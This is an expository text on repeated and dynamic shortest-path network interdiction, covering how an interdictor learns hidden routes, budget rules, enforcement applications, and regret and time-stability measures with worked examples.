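An interdictor unsure of the destination would need to weigh the possible journeys against each other, as the authorities do in the thesis *Stochastic network interdiction*. Knowing the arcs would still help, but the interdictor could learn less from one journey about the next.

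The evader can be a different person in each round. Ketkov and Prokopyev suggest imagining a team that sends out one traveller per round. If each traveller considers only their own journey, the team behaves like a greedy evader. If the team has a common plan, one traveller may accept a longer route to make a later traveller's journey easier.

### What each player sees

As in the single-round game, the evader sees the blocks before setting out, so the loss is the cost of the chosen path. Ketkov and Prokopyev take this to mean that the evader can somehow monitor the interdictor, and note that the assumption is standard in the field. If the evader could not see the blocks, it would have to guess where they were, and the interdictor would have a reason to make them hard to guess.

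A greedy evader needs to know only the network and the current blocks. An evader who plans ahead also has to predict how the interdictor will respond, so Ketkov and Prokopyev assume that the evader knows the budget k. They also let the evader choose a path based on everything that has happened so far, including what the interdictor knew at the start. These assumptions are demanding. A smuggling group may well discover where today's patrols are, but it would need an informer or a long memory to know which routes the police have on file.

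The interdictor gets perfect feedback, meaning that after every round it knows exactly which arcs the evader used and what each one cost. It therefore adds all of P_t to the known network. *Sequential Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Learning*, by Borrero and colleagues, calls this feedback "Value-Perfect" and also considers an interdictor who observes only the total cost. *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Limited Feedback* applies that weaker form to shortest paths. In the five-node example, an interdictor who saw only the total would learn after round 1 that a path of cost 3 exists, but would have no arc to block in round 2 unless it already knew some.

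Under perfect feedback, the interdictor can watch the evader's whole journey but cannot intervene until it ends. Ketkov and Prokopyev justify this by distinguishing the ability to observe from the ability to react, since a satellite or drone may record a route that no patrol can reach in time. They contrast the repeated game with a dynamic model in which the interdictor may add blocks whenever the evader arrives at a node, and the evader may change course along the way. Because the interdictor in the repeated game can respond only between journeys, what it learns is useful only if the evader comes back.

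### Breaking ties

Ties can matter a great deal in the repeated game, because blocks that look equally good on the known network can have different effects on the real one. In round 2 of the example, one choice gave the evader a loss of 4 and another a loss of 10. Ties hardly matter in a single round with full information, since all sets of k most vital arcs cause the same loss.

Ketkov and Prokopyev therefore assume that the interdictor breaks ties by a fixed, deterministic and consistent rule. Consistency means that if the interdictor picks one set of blocks from several equally good ones, it must also pick that set when some of the others are removed. The interdictor can meet this condition by ranking all possible sets of blocks in advance and always taking the highest-ranked of the best ones. The blocks in the table above come from a ranking that begins with 1→2 and 2→3, then 3→4 and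 1→3, then 1→2 and 3→4. In each round, the interdictor uses the first pair on the list that is optimal for the arcs it knows.

The tie-breaking rule lets an evader who plans ahead work out the interdictor's reply to each possible path. If the interdictor broke ties at random, the evader could compare only expected totals. In round 2, for instance, an interdictor who picked one of the three pairs of known arcs at random would impose an average loss of 6, though the actual loss would be 4 or 10.

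For most of their analysis, Ketkov and Prokopyev replace this general rule with a particular opponent, the greedy semi-oracle. This interdictor knows the whole network and the evader's policy, but must still block k most vital arcs of the *known* network. It can use its extra knowledge only to break ties, choosing the blocks that maximize the evader's loss in the current round. If several sets are still tied, it prefers the one with the most arcs. In the example, it blocks 1→2 and 3→4 in round 2. Assuming a semi-oracle is cautious for an evader in the current round, but the semi-oracle does not plan for later rounds. In round 3 it has to move a block like any other greedy interdictor, and over five rounds it gains nothing from its better choice in round 2.

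The evader can also face ties. If the interdictor blocks only 2→3, then 1→2→4 and 1→3→4 both cost 4, but the first reveals 2→4 and the second reveals 1→3. The evader's choice does not affect the loss in that round but may affect later losses. *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information* therefore requires the evader to be consistent, and Ketkov and Prokopyev modelled their rule for the interdictor on this requirement.

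### Which arcs the interdictor can block

The interdictor may block only arcs that it already knows. This assumption makes learning necessary and is why the interdictor in the example does nothing in round 1. It makes sense for hidden routes, since nobody can post a guard at a tunnel without knowing where it is. Borrero and colleagues use the same idea in their more general model, where the interdictor discovers a new activity of the other side by observing it and learns at the same time which of its own resources can interfere with that activity.

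But restricting blocks to known arcs also rules out sensible guesses. The interdictor knows every node and might suspect that two neighbouring villages have a path between them. If it could act on such guesses, it might block 1→2 and 3→4 in round 1 and collect 10 from the start. A model that allowed this would have to specify the interdictor's beliefs about arcs it has never seen, and the results would depend on those beliefs. Where the authorities have good maps, a modeller can put the mapped roads into A_0 and leave only the hidden routes for the interdictor to discover.

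Each block lasts for one round. If blocks stayed in place and the interdictor received k more each round, even a small budget would eventually close the network. The interdictor can also move blocks between rounds without penalty, so it keeps one in place only if that location is still among the best to block. These assumptions fit patrols better than walls or permanent sensors.

The last restriction, carried over from the single-round game, is that no k arcs form a cut of the whole network. Without it, the interdictor could block every path and the game could not continue. In the five-node network with k = 3, this would happen by round 5 at the latest, because the interdictor would know all seven arcs and could block 1→2, 1→3 and 1→5. It could happen as early as round 3 if the interdictor, after seeing 1→2→3→4 and 1→5→4, blocked 1→2, 3→4 and 1→5, which happens to close the unseen paths too.

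The rules ensure that the interdictor cannot cut every path in the real network, but this restriction does not apply to the known network, which may contain only one or two paths. In rounds 2 to 4 of the example, the interdictor could cut every path it knew. Under the greedy rule, it must then rank an arrangement that leaves no known path above any arrangement that leaves one, however long. This convention makes the interdictor give up a good pair of blocks after the early loss of 10 in favor of blocks that cut every known path.

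### Two models with the same rules

The two base models share this order of events. They differ mainly in which player the authors leave free to choose:

| | *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information* | Ketkov and Prokopyev |
|---|---|---|
| Interdictor | may follow any policy | always greedy |
| Evader | always greedy | may follow any policy |
| Costs of the arcs known at the start | sometimes only upper and lower bounds | exact |
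| Feedback on the evader's path | exact arcs and costs | exact in the theory, noisy in some experiments |
| Question | how should the interdictor block while learning? | how can the evader exploit a greedy interdictor? |

The difference in initial information changes what "greedy" means. An interdictor that knows only that an arc costs between 2 and 6 must choose a value before it can compute the shortest known path. In the "greedy and robust" policies of *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information*, the interdictor uses the value that is worst for the evader, here 6, until the evader travels the arc and reveals the true cost. Ketkov and Prokopyev give the interdictor the exact cost of every arc it knows, so their policies are simply greedy. They observe that this is less favourable to the evader. Because the interdictor never misjudges the cost of an arc it knows,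 any advantage the evader gains must come from arcs the interdictor has not seen and from the interdictor's short-sightedness.

Within a round, the interdictor moves first and the evader replies. Between rounds, the evader leads, because its path determines what the interdictor knows, and a greedy interdictor chooses its next blocks from that knowledge by a fixed rule. Ketkov and Prokopyev therefore write the whole game as the evader's optimisation problem, which is to choose paths P_1 to P_T that minimise the cumulative loss, given that each path changes the known network and hence the next blocks.

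Each model assumes that one player is greedy, so neither covers games in which both players plan ahead. The assumption is easier to justify for the evader than for the interdictor. A greedy evader can reasonably represent unconnected travellers who each want the quickest route, or someone who does not realise that the interdictor is learning. Ketkov and Prokopyev defend the greedy interdictor by arguing that greedy blocking is intuitive, easy to carry out and has good theoretical guarantees. But those guarantees assume a greedy evader, so an interdictor who suspects that the evader is planning ahead has less reason to trust them. Perfect feedback may raise that suspicion, for example by revealing an arc on a shorter open path that the evader earlier passed up. Ketkov and Prokopyev call their approach "somewhat stylized" and present it as a step towards models with more sophisticated players.

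## How the budget is renewed, shared or saved

In the repeated game so far, the interdictor gets k new blocks every round and loses any it does not use. But a police force may have one sum of overtime money for the whole year, and a bridge that an air force destroys stays down. To isolate the effect of the budget rule, suppose both players know the whole network from the start.

Let v(j) be the evader's shortest-path cost once the interdictor has blocked the best j arcs, so that v(k) = z*. In Ketkov and Prokopyev's version of the five-node network, which adds an arc 1→4 of cost 10, v(0) = 3, v(1) = 4 and v(2) = v(3) = 10.

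### One stock for all the rounds

Suppose the interdictor has B blocks for the whole game, each of which lasts one round. If it uses j_t of them in round t, its problem is:

maximize v(j_1) + … + v(j_T), subject to: j_1 + … + j_T ≤ B

This game is simple because the evader's path has no effect on later rounds. Later play depends only on how many blocks and rounds remain, and no choice of path changes either number. The evader should therefore always take the shortest open path. If the interdictor uses j blocks in a round, it should place them on the j most vital arcs, and the evader's loss is then v(j). The interdictor therefore only has to decide how to divide its blocks among the rounds.

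If W_t(b) is the most the interdictor can get from b blocks with t rounds to go, then W_0(b) = 0 and

W_t(b) = max { v(j) + W_(t−1)(b − j) : 0 ≤ j ≤ b }

These values are quick to compute once v(0) to v(B) are known. Finding v takes longer, since each value requires solving a single-round interdiction problem. The assumption about cuts also has to be stronger than before. An interdictor with a stock of blocks can use all of them in one round, so either no set of B arcs may form a cut or the rules must limit the number of blocks per round.

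Over two rounds, the five-node network gives these results:

| Budget rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, renewed each round | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Stock of two one-round blocks, used together | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Stock of two one-round blocks, one per round | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Two permanent removals, both in round 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One permanent removal in each round | 4 | 10 | 14 |

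Part of the gap between 20 and 13 arises because renewal supplies four one-round blocks and the stock supplies only two. The gap between 13 and 8 comes entirely from how the interdictor divides the same stock.

### When to concentrate

With two blocks and two rounds, using both blocks in one round yields v(2) + v(0), and using one in each round yields 2v(1). Using both in one round is better exactly when the second block adds more than the first, that is, when v(2) − v(1) > v(1) − v(0). In the five-node network, the first block adds 1 and the second adds 6, so the interdictor should close all the short paths in one round and leave the other unguarded.

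Splitting the blocks is better if four separate arcs run straight from source to sink at costs of 3, 7, 9 and 10. The first block adds 4 to the evader's cost and the second adds only 2, so using both in one round yields a total of 9 + 3 = 12, while using one in each round yields 7 + 7 = 14. As a rough rule, spreading blocks out works better when one route is much better than the rest, and concentrating them works better when the evader has several overlapping routes of similar cost, since a single block then moves the evader to the next one.

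If each extra block adds at least as much as the one before, the interdictor should concentrate its blocks in as few rounds as possible. If each extra block adds no more than the one before, it should spread them as evenly as possible across rounds. Many networks fit neither description. In the five-node network, the first three blocks add 1, 6 and 0, so the interdictor does best to use blocks in pairs. With four blocks, four rounds and a limit of three blocks per round, using two pairs yields a total of 10 + 10 + 3 + 3 = 26. Using one block per round yields 16, and using three in one round and one in another yields 20.

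The best gain per block is the largest value of (v(j) − v(0))/j. In the five-node network it is 3.5, reached at j = 2. The total cannot exceed T·v(0) plus B times the best gain per block. In the last example this bound is 12 + 14 = 26, and the two pairs reach it, so they are optimal.

With full information and identical rounds, the interdictor can leave any of the rounds unguarded without changing the result. An interdictor that still had to learn the network would have a reason to save its blocks until it knew where to put them.

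### Permanent removals

An interdictor with B permanent removals should make all of them in round 1, because waiting has no benefit and lets the evader use arcs that could already be gone. The total over T rounds is then T·v(B), the same as with B blocks renewed every round.

The problem is harder if the interdictor gains removals over time, say one per round. The arcs removed by round 2 must then include the one removed in round 1, and the best pair may not contain the best single arc. This happens in the earlier network, which has arcs s→u, s→v, u→w, v→w and w→f of length 1, u→f and v→f of length 3, and s→f of length 10. Removing w→f first raises the cost to 4, but no second removal can raise it further, so the total over the two rounds is 8. The interdictor does better to remove s→u first, even though this leaves the cost at 3 because the evader switches to an equally short path through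 v. Removing s→v in round 2 then raises the cost to 10, for a total of 13.

This conflict does not arise in the five-node network. Removing 1→2 and then 3→4 gives values of 4 and then 10, each the best possible in its round.

### Unequal prices and carrying money over

Some arcs cost more to block than others, as a motorway costs more to patrol than a mountain track. Croella and colleagues therefore give each arc its own whole-number price and limit the total price of the blocks. The function v can still describe the problem, with j now measured in money.

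Saving budget between rounds is more valuable when some arcs take more units to block than others. Suppose that in the five-node network, blocking 1→2 or 3→4 takes 2 units and blocking any other arc takes 1. One unit still raises the evader's cost to 4, by blocking 2→3. Raising it to 10 now takes three units instead of two, because every pair of blocks that does so includes at least one of the 2-unit arcs.

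Suppose the interdictor receives two budget units in each of two rounds. If unused units expire, it wastes the second unit each time and gets a payoff of 4 per round, or 8 in total. If it can save unused units, it can use one in round 1 and three in round 2, for a total payoff of 14.

### A budget spent during one journey

An interdictor may also have to ration its blocks within a single journey. In *Dynamic shortest-path interdiction* (Sefair and Smith, 2016), the interdictor can act each time the evader reaches a node, and the evader can change course in response. The interdictor has b attacks for the whole journey. Each attack slows travel along an arc for the rest of the game instead of closing it.

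Waiting can help the interdictor, as in a network with arcs s→u, s→w, u→f, w→f and u→w, each of length 1. The interdictor has one attack, which adds 5 to the length of an arc. If it must attack before the evader leaves s, at least one of the two paths of length 2 remains clear, and the evader takes it. If the interdictor waits until the evader reaches u or w, it can attack the arc from there to f. An evader at w must use the attacked arc, for a total length of 7, but an evader at u can go through w instead, for a total of 3. The evader therefore goes to u, and its path has length 3 rather than 2.

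Waiting helps because the interdictor no longer has to guess which branch the evader will take. If the evader had to commit to a whole path before the attack, the interdictor could strike that path and force a cost of 7. *Mathematical Approaches to WMD Defense and Vulnerability Assessments of Dynamic Networks* (Smith, 2016) describes the same ordering in general terms. The attacker does worst in ordinary interdiction, where it must spend its whole budget first, and best in robust optimisation, where it strikes after the path is fixed. The dynamic game falls in between.

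Sefair and Smith showed that the interdictor loses nothing by attacking only arcs that leave the evader's current node. It can postpone an attack farther ahead until the evader gets there, and the evader may never get there. In an acyclic network, where no route leads back to a node already visited, this makes it possible to solve the game backwards from the sink. Let C(i, r) be the cost still to come when the evader is at node i and the interdictor has r attacks left. Then C(f, r) = 0, and at every other node

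C(i, r) = max over sets S of at most r arcs leaving i of min over arcs i→j of { c_ij + (d_ij if i→j is in S) + C(j, r − |S|) }

In the example, C(w, 0) = 1 and C(w, 1) = 6, while C(u, 0) = 1 and C(u, 1) = 2. At s, attacking at once yields 2. Waiting yields the smaller of 1 + C(u, 1) = 3 and 1 + C(w, 1) = 7, so C(s, 1) = 3.

The number of cases is only the number of nodes times b + 1, and each is easy to solve. Once the interdictor has decided how many attacks to make at a node, it should use them on the onward options that would otherwise be shortest for the evader. Khachiyan and colleagues used nearly the same step for separate allowances at each node. It works here with a shared budget because the interdictor sees which way the evader goes and can save the remaining attacks for that branch.

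If the network has cycles, the evader's node and the remaining budget are not enough to determine the remaining cost. If an arc u→s, also at cost 1, replaces u→w in the example, the evader goes to u, finds u→f attacked, returns to s and goes through w, for a total cost of 4. When the evader is at u and the interdictor has no attacks left, the remaining cost is 1 if u→f is intact and 3 if it is not. The calculation therefore has to track which arcs the interdictor has attacked, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly with b. The general problem is NP-hard, though Smith notes that it can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed b.

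Sefair and Smith also found lower and upper bounds that are quick to compute. They get the lower bound by assuming that each attack expires after the evader's next move, so earlier attacks no longer matter and the node and budget are again enough to describe the state. They get the upper bound by deleting arcs until no cycles remain, which cannot help the evader.

Bochkarev and Smith's *Monte Carlo tree search for dynamic shortest-path interdiction* (2024) uses these bounds in a heuristic that tries promising moves and estimates their value by playing the rest of the game at random. They compared it with the exact method on Sefair and Smith's 30 test networks, which started with 10 or 20 nodes. On the five densest networks, with about 270 arcs each, the exact method took at most 0.02 seconds for one attack and about 3 seconds for two, but 30 to 42 minutes for three. The heuristic took 5 to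 9 seconds for three attacks. It matched the exact value on all 30 networks with one attack, on 27 with two and on 25 with three. Its largest error was a value of 41 where the exact value was 47.

Their exact values also help determine how to divide a stock of attacks between journeys. On one network, the evader's cost was 25, 26 and 35 with one, two and three attacks, and on another it was 27, 40 and 47. Suppose an interdictor has four attacks for two journeys and must use at least one on each. On the first network it should use three on one journey and one on the other, for a total cost of 60 instead of 52. On the second it should use two on each, for a total of 80 instead of 74. On a third network the cost stayed at 2 whatever the budget, so all the attacks would be better used elsewhere.

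Waiting is even more important in a more recent model. Aman, Tayyebi and Abdolahzadeh (2026), in *Dynamic maximum capacity path interdiction with asymmetric information*, study a traveller who wants a wide path, meaning one whose narrowest arc is wide. The traveller sees only the arcs leaving the current node and always takes the widest. The interdictor knows the whole network and has one budget for the journey. Narrowing an arc uses a fixed amount of the budget, for example to move equipment there, plus an amount for each unit of width removed.

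In one example, the interdictor has a budget of 3 and the fixed prices are zero. The traveller would normally follow a path of width 4. If the interdictor spends its whole budget at node 1 on the arc the traveller is about to take, the traveller turns onto a path of width 5, which is worse for the interdictor. If the interdictor waits one more move, it can narrow the traveller's last arc from 4 to 1.

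Aman and colleagues solve this game in polynomial time, even on networks with cycles. For each node, their algorithm finds the least budget needed to steer the traveller there and spends the rest on the arcs leaving it. It then picks the node that gives the narrowest path. This works because the traveller is short-sighted and one narrow arc is enough to limit a whole path. Neither is true in Sefair and Smith's game, where the evader plans ahead and every delay along the route adds to the total.

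### Budgets in models of enforcement

In police work, one operation often makes the next one possible, so the order of spending matters even when the total is fixed. Malaviya, Rainwater and Sharkey (2012) worked with city drug enforcement officials to model this in *Multi-period network interdiction problems with applications to city-level drug enforcement*. Their model schedules law enforcement activities over several periods against the members of a drug supply chain. The police must carry out other interdictions before they can arrest a high-ranking criminal. The collaboration also gave the researchers a systematic way to generate realistic test cases.

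A small example shows why such a requirement changes the best use of a budget. Suppose the police can make one arrest a month for two months, and a network moves 8 kilograms of drugs a month, all from one supplier. Arresting dealer A would cut the flow by 3 kilograms a month and arresting dealer B by 2, but only B can lead them to the supplier. If they arrest A and then B, 5 kilograms get through in the first month and 3 in the second, a total of 8. If they arrest B and then the supplier, 6 get through in the first month and none in the second, a total of 6. It is better to arrest B first, even though arresting A has the larger immediate effect. The same is true of permanent removals that arrive one at a time. Enayaty Ahangar (2017) also measures total flow over time, in a large-scale scheduling model where the interdictor minimises the cumulative maximum flow.

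Arrests resemble permanent removals only as long as nobody takes the arrested person's place. Kosmas, Sharkey and Mitchell (2022) let the network restructure after interdictions and applied their model to synthetic domestic sex trafficking networks. They found that preventing the recruitment of prospective victims may be as essential as interdicting existing participants. In the five-node network, two permanent removals are worth 20 over two rounds, but only 13 if the evader can restore both arcs before round 2.

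Enforcement agencies also have to spend part of their budget on intelligence. In the basic repeated game, the interdictor already sees every path, so it can spend its whole budget on blocks. *A Markov Decision Process approach for balancing intelligence and interdiction operations* (Baycik, Sharkey and Rainwater, 2020) instead has law enforcement divide its resources between gathering intelligence and acting on it. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choices in which each action affects the chances of what happens next. An officer assigned to watch a route is not available to block it, so learning the network leaves fewer resources for blocking even before the evader exploits what the interdictor does not know.

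## Measuring play over many rounds

An interdictor that starts with little knowledge of the network usually imposes less than z* on the evader at first. One can measure this shortfall by how much the evader saves, or by how many rounds pass before the savings stop. A way of playing that does better on one measure can do worse on the other.

### Loss, regret and time-stability

The simplest measure is the evader's cumulative loss:

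L_T = ℓ(P_1) + ℓ(P_2) + … + ℓ(P_T)

Ketkov and Prokopyev compare evasion policies by their cumulative loss. A policy is a rule that determines a player's next move based on everything the player has seen so far. For a given network, budget, number of rounds and initial information, they say that one evasion policy strongly dominates another if its cumulative loss is lower.

The raw total is less useful for judging an interdictor, because a loss of 31 may be excellent on one network and poor on another. Regret corrects for this by comparing each round with the full-information value:

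- Instantaneous regret in round t: z* − ℓ(P_t)
- Cumulative regret: R_T = (z* − ℓ(P_1)) + … + (z* − ℓ(P_T)) = T·z* − L_T

Against a greedy evader, instantaneous regret is never negative, because no set of k blocks can make the shortest path longer than z*. An evader who plans ahead may choose a path longer than z*, which makes the regret for that round negative.

Time-stability ignores the size of the shortfall and counts rounds:

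- Time-stability: τ = the smallest t ≥ 0 such that ℓ(P_r) = z* in every round r after t

Borrero and colleagues number their periods from 0, so they can define time-stability as the first period from which the loss stays at z*. With rounds numbered from 1, that period is round τ + 1.

For the five-round game on the five-node network, where z* is 10, the measures are as follows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
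|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evader's loss | 3 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Instantaneous regret | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative regret | 7 | 13 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The interdictor holds the evader at 10 from round 4 onwards, so τ = 3.

A bound on time-stability also gives a bound on regret. If the evader can save at most U in one round, then R_T ≤ U·τ, because only the first τ rounds can add regret. In the five-node network, U is 7, the difference between 10 and the length of the overall shortest path, so the bound is 21. The actual regret is 19.

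There is also a bound in the other direction, because a network has finitely many paths and any round that misses z* must miss it by at least some fixed positive amount. If an interdictor keeps missing z* forever, its regret therefore grows without limit. In an endless game against a greedy evader, regret is thus finite exactly when time-stability is finite.

In many learning problems, total regret cannot stop growing. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy each round without knowing the followers' payoffs or how common each type of follower is. Its algorithm has regret of order √T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of leader actions is fixed. At that rate, playing four times as many rounds roughly doubles the total regret, so the average per round shrinks towards zero although the total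 keeps growing. The interdictor's problem is easier because the evader's costs never change and the feedback contains no noise, so observing an arc once reveals its cost.

### Low regret and fast convergence

Two runs can have the same regret but different time-stabilities. In another run on the five-node network, the interdictor happened to choose better blocks in round 2 and then moved one of them, and the losses were 3, 10, 4, 4 and 10. The regret is again 19, but the interdictor does not hold the evader at 10 until round 5, so τ is 4 instead of 3.

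The two measures can also rank policies in opposite orders. Take a network with these routes from s to f, and an interdictor with a budget of 2:

- s→p→u→f and s→q→u→f, where every arc costs 1, so each route costs 3
- s→r→f, which costs 9
- s→f, a direct arc that costs 10

The best blocks are u→f and s→r, which leave the evader only the direct arc, so z* is 10. Suppose that at first the interdictor knows only s→p and s→q. If it blocks both in every round, the evader always takes a path of length 9, so the regret is 1 per round. That path doesn't use u→f, so the interdictor never learns that u→f exists.

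Alternatively, the interdictor can block both arcs in round 1, which reveals s→r→f, and leave them open in round 2. The evader's path then has a length of only 3, but it reveals u→f. From round 3 on, the interdictor blocks u→f and s→r, and the evader's path has a length of 10. This policy has a regret of 1 + 7 = 8 and a time-stability of 2.

Over five rounds, the interdictor that never learns has lower regret than the one that learns, 5 against 8. Their regret is equal at eight rounds, and over 20 rounds the interdictor that learns has the lower regret, 8 against 20. Measured by time-stability, the interdictor that learns is better at every horizon longer than two rounds.

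The choice of measure depends on how long the game will last and whether the interdictor knows this. *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information* uses both measures. Borrero and colleagues prefer time-stability in their later, more general model because an interdictor that knows it has reached stability has found a full-information solution and can be sure of losing nothing more. *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Limited Feedback* instead has the interdictor maximize the evader's cumulative cost over a finite horizon, so an improvement is worth making only if enough rounds remain to make up for what the interdictor gives up to achieve it.

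### Why no policy is best on every network

Borrero and colleagues call a blocking policy absolutely optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy on every network. In general, no such policy exists, because the interdictor sometimes has to choose before it has seen anything that distinguishes one possible network from another.

A small case with a budget of 1 shows the difficulty. Suppose arcs s→u and u→f each have length 1 and a direct arc s→f has length 10. The network also has one detour through a node v, made of two arcs of length 1. The interdictor does not know whether this detour is s→v→u, which avoids the first arc of the short path, or u→v→f, which avoids the second.

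In round 1 the interdictor knows no arcs. The evader takes s→u→f at a cost of 2 whichever detour exists, so the interdictor sees exactly the same thing in both cases. In round 2 it has to choose which of the two arcs to block. If the detour avoids the blocked arc, the evader pays 3 and reveals the detour, and the interdictor blocks the other arc from then on. If the interdictor picks the right arc, the evader pays 10 at once. Over three or more rounds, the regrets are:

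| Block in round 2 | The detour is s→v→u | The detour is u→v→f |
|---|---|---|
| s→u | 15 | 8 |
| u→f | 8 | 15 |

Any policy that achieves a regret of 8 on one of these networks must do worse on the other. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 11.5 on both, which protects against the worst case but doesn't match the best result on either network.

More careful reasoning cannot remove the conflict, since the two networks call for different blocks after the same history.

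### What makes a class of policies efficient

Even if no single policy is best in every case, some policies can be ruled out as needlessly bad. *Sequential Shortest Path Interdiction with Incomplete Information* does this for whole classes of policies, calling a class efficient if it passes certain tests. Ketkov and Prokopyev describe what an efficient class must do.

First, every policy in the class must find an optimal full-information solution within a finite number of rounds. This rules out the interdictor that blocks s→p and s→q forever. Its result is good in every round, but it never finds out that it could force the evader to take a path of length 10.

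The policy must then keep to that solution for the rest of the game. An interdictor that finds the best blocks but lifts them every tenth round to check whether it has missed something fails this test. In the five-node network, each check adds 7 to its regret, so 100 further rounds would add 70. The test would be poor if costs could change, because occasional checks could then be useful.

Finally, the class must not be dominated. For any initial information and any policy outside the class, some policy in the class must be strictly better, by regret or by time-stability, on at least one network that fits the initial information. This rules out a class of unnecessarily slow policies. For example, an interdictor that starts with no information, leaves the network open for four rounds, and then blocks greedily passes the first two tests. But the evader repeats the same shortest path while the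 network is open, so the interdictor learns nothing after round 1. An interdictor that follows the same greedy rule from round 2 does at least as well on every network.

The test against domination is easy to pass. For each policy outside the class, some policy in the class must do better on at least one network, and it can be a different policy each time. An outside policy could do better on most realistic networks and the class would still pass. Greedy blocking with cautious cost estimates passes against a greedy evader, but it may not be the best choice for a particular border or city. Borrero and colleagues later replaced the test with a comparison of worst-case time-stability among problems of the same size.

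### The oracle and the semi-oracle

Regret compares the interdictor with an oracle, an interdictor that knows the whole network and may block any arc from round 1. The oracle's regret and time-stability are zero on every network, so, as Borrero and colleagues point out, it gives only a trivial lower bound on time-stability. Comparison with the oracle does not separate the interdictor's avoidable mistakes from losses that nobody in its position could have prevented.

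In the five-node game, the interdictor starts with no known arcs and so cannot block anything in round 1. Its regret of 7 in that round therefore does not reflect its judgement. The semi-oracle benchmark accounts for this restriction by using a hypothetical interdictor that knows the whole network but may block only arcs that the actual interdictor knew at the start or that the evader has since revealed.

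After the evader reveals 1→2→3→4 in round 1, the semi-oracle blocks 1→2 and 3→4 and keeps them blocked. Over five rounds:

| Interdictor | Evader's losses | Cumulative loss | Regret | Time-stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Semi-oracle | 3, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 43 | 7 | 1 |
| Greedy interdictor | 3, 4, 4, 10, 10 | 31 | 19 | 3 |

The greedy interdictor has a regret of 19, of which 7 comes from having no arcs to block at first and 12 from not knowing where the remaining routes are. Ketkov and Prokopyev's greedy semi-oracle, which can use its knowledge only to break ties, also gets a total of just 31.

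The semi-oracle also measures the value of initial information. If the interdictor knows 1→2 and 3→4 from the start, the semi-oracle forces a loss of 10 in round 1, which is 7 more than with no initial information, and has no regret. If the interdictor instead knows all the other arcs except 2→3, namely 1→3, 2→4, 1→5 and 5→4, the semi-oracle does no better than with no initial information. The loss in round 1 is still 3 because none of those arcs lies on the shortest path 1→2→3→4.

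Borrero and colleagues also defend this benchmark on the grounds that, for any one network, some policy matches the semi-oracle's time-stability, because an interdictor could happen to follow a rule that prescribes exactly the right blocks. But no one could adopt the semi-oracle as a policy. In the example with the hidden detour, it blocks u→f on one network and s→u on the other after the same history, and so has a regret of 8 on both, whereas a real interdictor has no basis for choosing differently.

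Regret is harder to apply to the evader. In online learning problems where the available actions change from round to round, regret usually compares a player with one who always takes the best-ranked action available. Ketkov and Prokopyev observe that in this game such a player is the greedy evader. The comparison also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that the evader's choices determine what the interdictor learns and therefore which paths are open later.

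### Computing the semi-oracle's plan

Finding the semi-oracle's best plan requires optimizing over all the rounds together, because a block in one round affects which arcs the evader reveals. Borrero and colleagues first state the problem on two levels, with the evader's optimization inside the interdictor's, and then convert it to a single mixed-integer program. For shortest paths, one way to write this program is with the node labels from the single-round problem.

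Let x_(a,t) be 1 if the interdictor blocks arc a in round t, and let y_(a,t) be 1 if the evader uses it. Each node v has a label π_(v,t) in each round, and M_a is a sufficiently long delay. To minimize regret, the program maximizes the evader's total cost, the sum of c_a y_(a,t) over all arcs and rounds. In every round t, it must satisfy these constraints:

1. Σ x_(a,t) ≤ k. The interdictor stays within its budget.
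2. x_(a,t) ≤ y_(a,1) + … + y_(a,t−1) for every arc a outside A_0. The interdictor can block an initially unknown arc only if the evader has already used it.
3. The values y_(a,t) send one unit of flow from s to f. The evader completes a journey.
4. y_(a,t) ≤ 1 − x_(a,t). The evader avoids blocked arcs.
5. π_(s,t) = 0, and π_(v,t) − π_(u,t) ≤ c_a + M_a x_(a,t) for every arc a from u to v. The sink's label cannot exceed the cost of any open path.
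6. Σ c_a y_(a,t) ≤ π_(f,t). The evader's own path costs no more than the sink's label, so it must be a shortest open path.

Each x and y is either 0 or 1. If the network has zero-cost cycles, the program must also prevent the evader from adding such a cycle to the journey, since this would reveal more arcs at no added cost.

The single-round program can omit the evader's path and keep only the labels, because only the path's length matters. The program for many rounds must identify the path itself, since its arcs determine what the interdictor can block next. If two open paths are equally short, the program may select the one that helps the interdictor, so its answer may overstate how well the interdictor can do but never understate it.

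Constraint 2 is the only one that links the rounds. Without it, the program splits into T separate copies of the single-round problem, and the answer is the oracle's T·z*. Because of this constraint, all the rounds have to go into one large program. For example, a network of 100 arcs over 15 rounds needs 3,000 binary variables.

To find the best time-stability instead, Borrero and colleagues minimize the number of rounds in which the evader's loss is less than z*. This works because known arcs stay known. Once the semi-oracle has forced a loss of z*, it can repeat the same blocks until the end, so under an optimal plan the loss never falls below z* again.

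One can solve the program for a short horizon and extend the solution to the full one. Suppose the best plan for five rounds ends with the evader taking a path of length z*. Repeating the fifth round's blocks for ten more rounds adds no regret. The resulting 15-round plan is optimal, because the first five rounds of any 15-round plan have at least as much regret as the best five-round plan.

The shortcut fails if the short plan ends below z*. In the network with two routes through u, the best plan for five rounds holds the evader at 9 in every round, and extending it to 15 rounds gives a regret of 15 instead of 8. The horizon must be long enough to make learning about u→f worthwhile, which takes at least eight rounds in this network.

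The semi-oracle's problem is NP-hard, and Borrero and colleagues expect standard solvers to handle only small and moderately sized cases. They used the semi-oracle to judge policies in experiments on a related problem, in which an attacker can disable at most three of a defender's 15 assets at a time. An interdictor could not use the semi-oracle in practice because it requires the full list of arcs.

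### What a sum of losses leaves out

Cumulative loss gives every round the same weight. If the evader may give up or the authorities may lose their funding, earlier rounds matter more. A common model multiplies the loss in round t by β^(t−1), where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the losses 3, 4, 4, 10 and 10 have a discounted total of about 23.7, while 3, 10, 4, 4 and 10 come to about 24.7. The undiscounted totals are equal, but with discounting the interdictor prefers the second run because of its early success, even though it takes longer to stabilize.

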